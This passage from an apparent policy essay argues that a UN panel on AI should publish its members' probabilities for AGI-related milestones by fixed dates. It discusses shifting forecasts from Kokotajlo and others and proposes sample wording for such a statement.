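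The UN panel gives no years in its outline of possible futures. Its "short-term" stage has larger models and early agents doing real tasks. The "medium-term" stage has coordinated networks of agents, advanced robots and "established governance frameworks". AI that improves itself, with exponential acceleration, comes only in the "long-term" stage. Lifland and colleagues expect something close to this in 2027. Most officials will take "long-term" to mean decades, so the wording favours the slower forecasts. The panel also assumes that governments will have working rules before AI starts improving itself, and whether they will is one of people's biggest worries.

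The UN panel documents disagreement well in its section on the economy, which sets out forecasts ranging from less than 1 per cent of extra productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel could have treated timing the same way.

### Whether a panel should print dates

There is a good case for leaving dates out. Experts have no track record of predicting AGI, since it has never happened, and their answers can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. A single year is also easy to remember and to separate from its meaning, as British MPs showed with the date for peak emissions. If the year passes without AGI, critics will use the missed date to discredit the rest of the report.

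Forecast dates also change too fast for an annual report, and the press can lag even further behind. In October 2026, Voss's article reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The 2034 date was his forecast from January, and he and his co-authors already had medians somewhat later than 2027 when *AI 2027* came out. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had brought forward his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and in November he expected one in 2027. These are different milestones, so they don't form a single trend, but an official who read the October headline would have had the wrong idea of what he thought.

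The main reply, from Schneider, is that ministers will use some date whether or not the panel gives one, because any five-year budget for AI assumes something about the next five years. If scientists are silent, ministers will hear from company leaders, whose predictions of human-level AI ran from 2026 to 2029 in Wladawsky-Berger's summary. Those leaders have products to sell, but in Todd's comparison they were closer to the truth than most experts. A minister can't sensibly weigh these facts without seeing what independent scientists think and why.

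Mowshowitz points out that, on either view of timelines, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027. But a minister will fund preparation for both outcomes only if the panel has made clear that serious people expect each one.

The objections are strongest against a single year for AGI, and a panel can do without one. It can choose a year within governments' planning period, define the milestone in plain words, and print its members' probabilities. The panel of ten might write:

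> Five of our members think there is a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2030, a commercial AI system will do nearly all office work better than most professionals. The other five put the chance at 4 per cent. Both estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The two groups disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up its own progress. All ten would raise their estimates if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects in independent tests.

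This takes up about as much space as a vague paragraph about uncertainty. No trial has tested how ministers would respond to it, and some would surely quote only the half they liked. The members should answer privately before they discuss the question, so that the most famous members don't pull the others towards their own number. The panel should then ask the same question in the same words every year, so that readers don't mistake a change in the question for a change in the experts' views.
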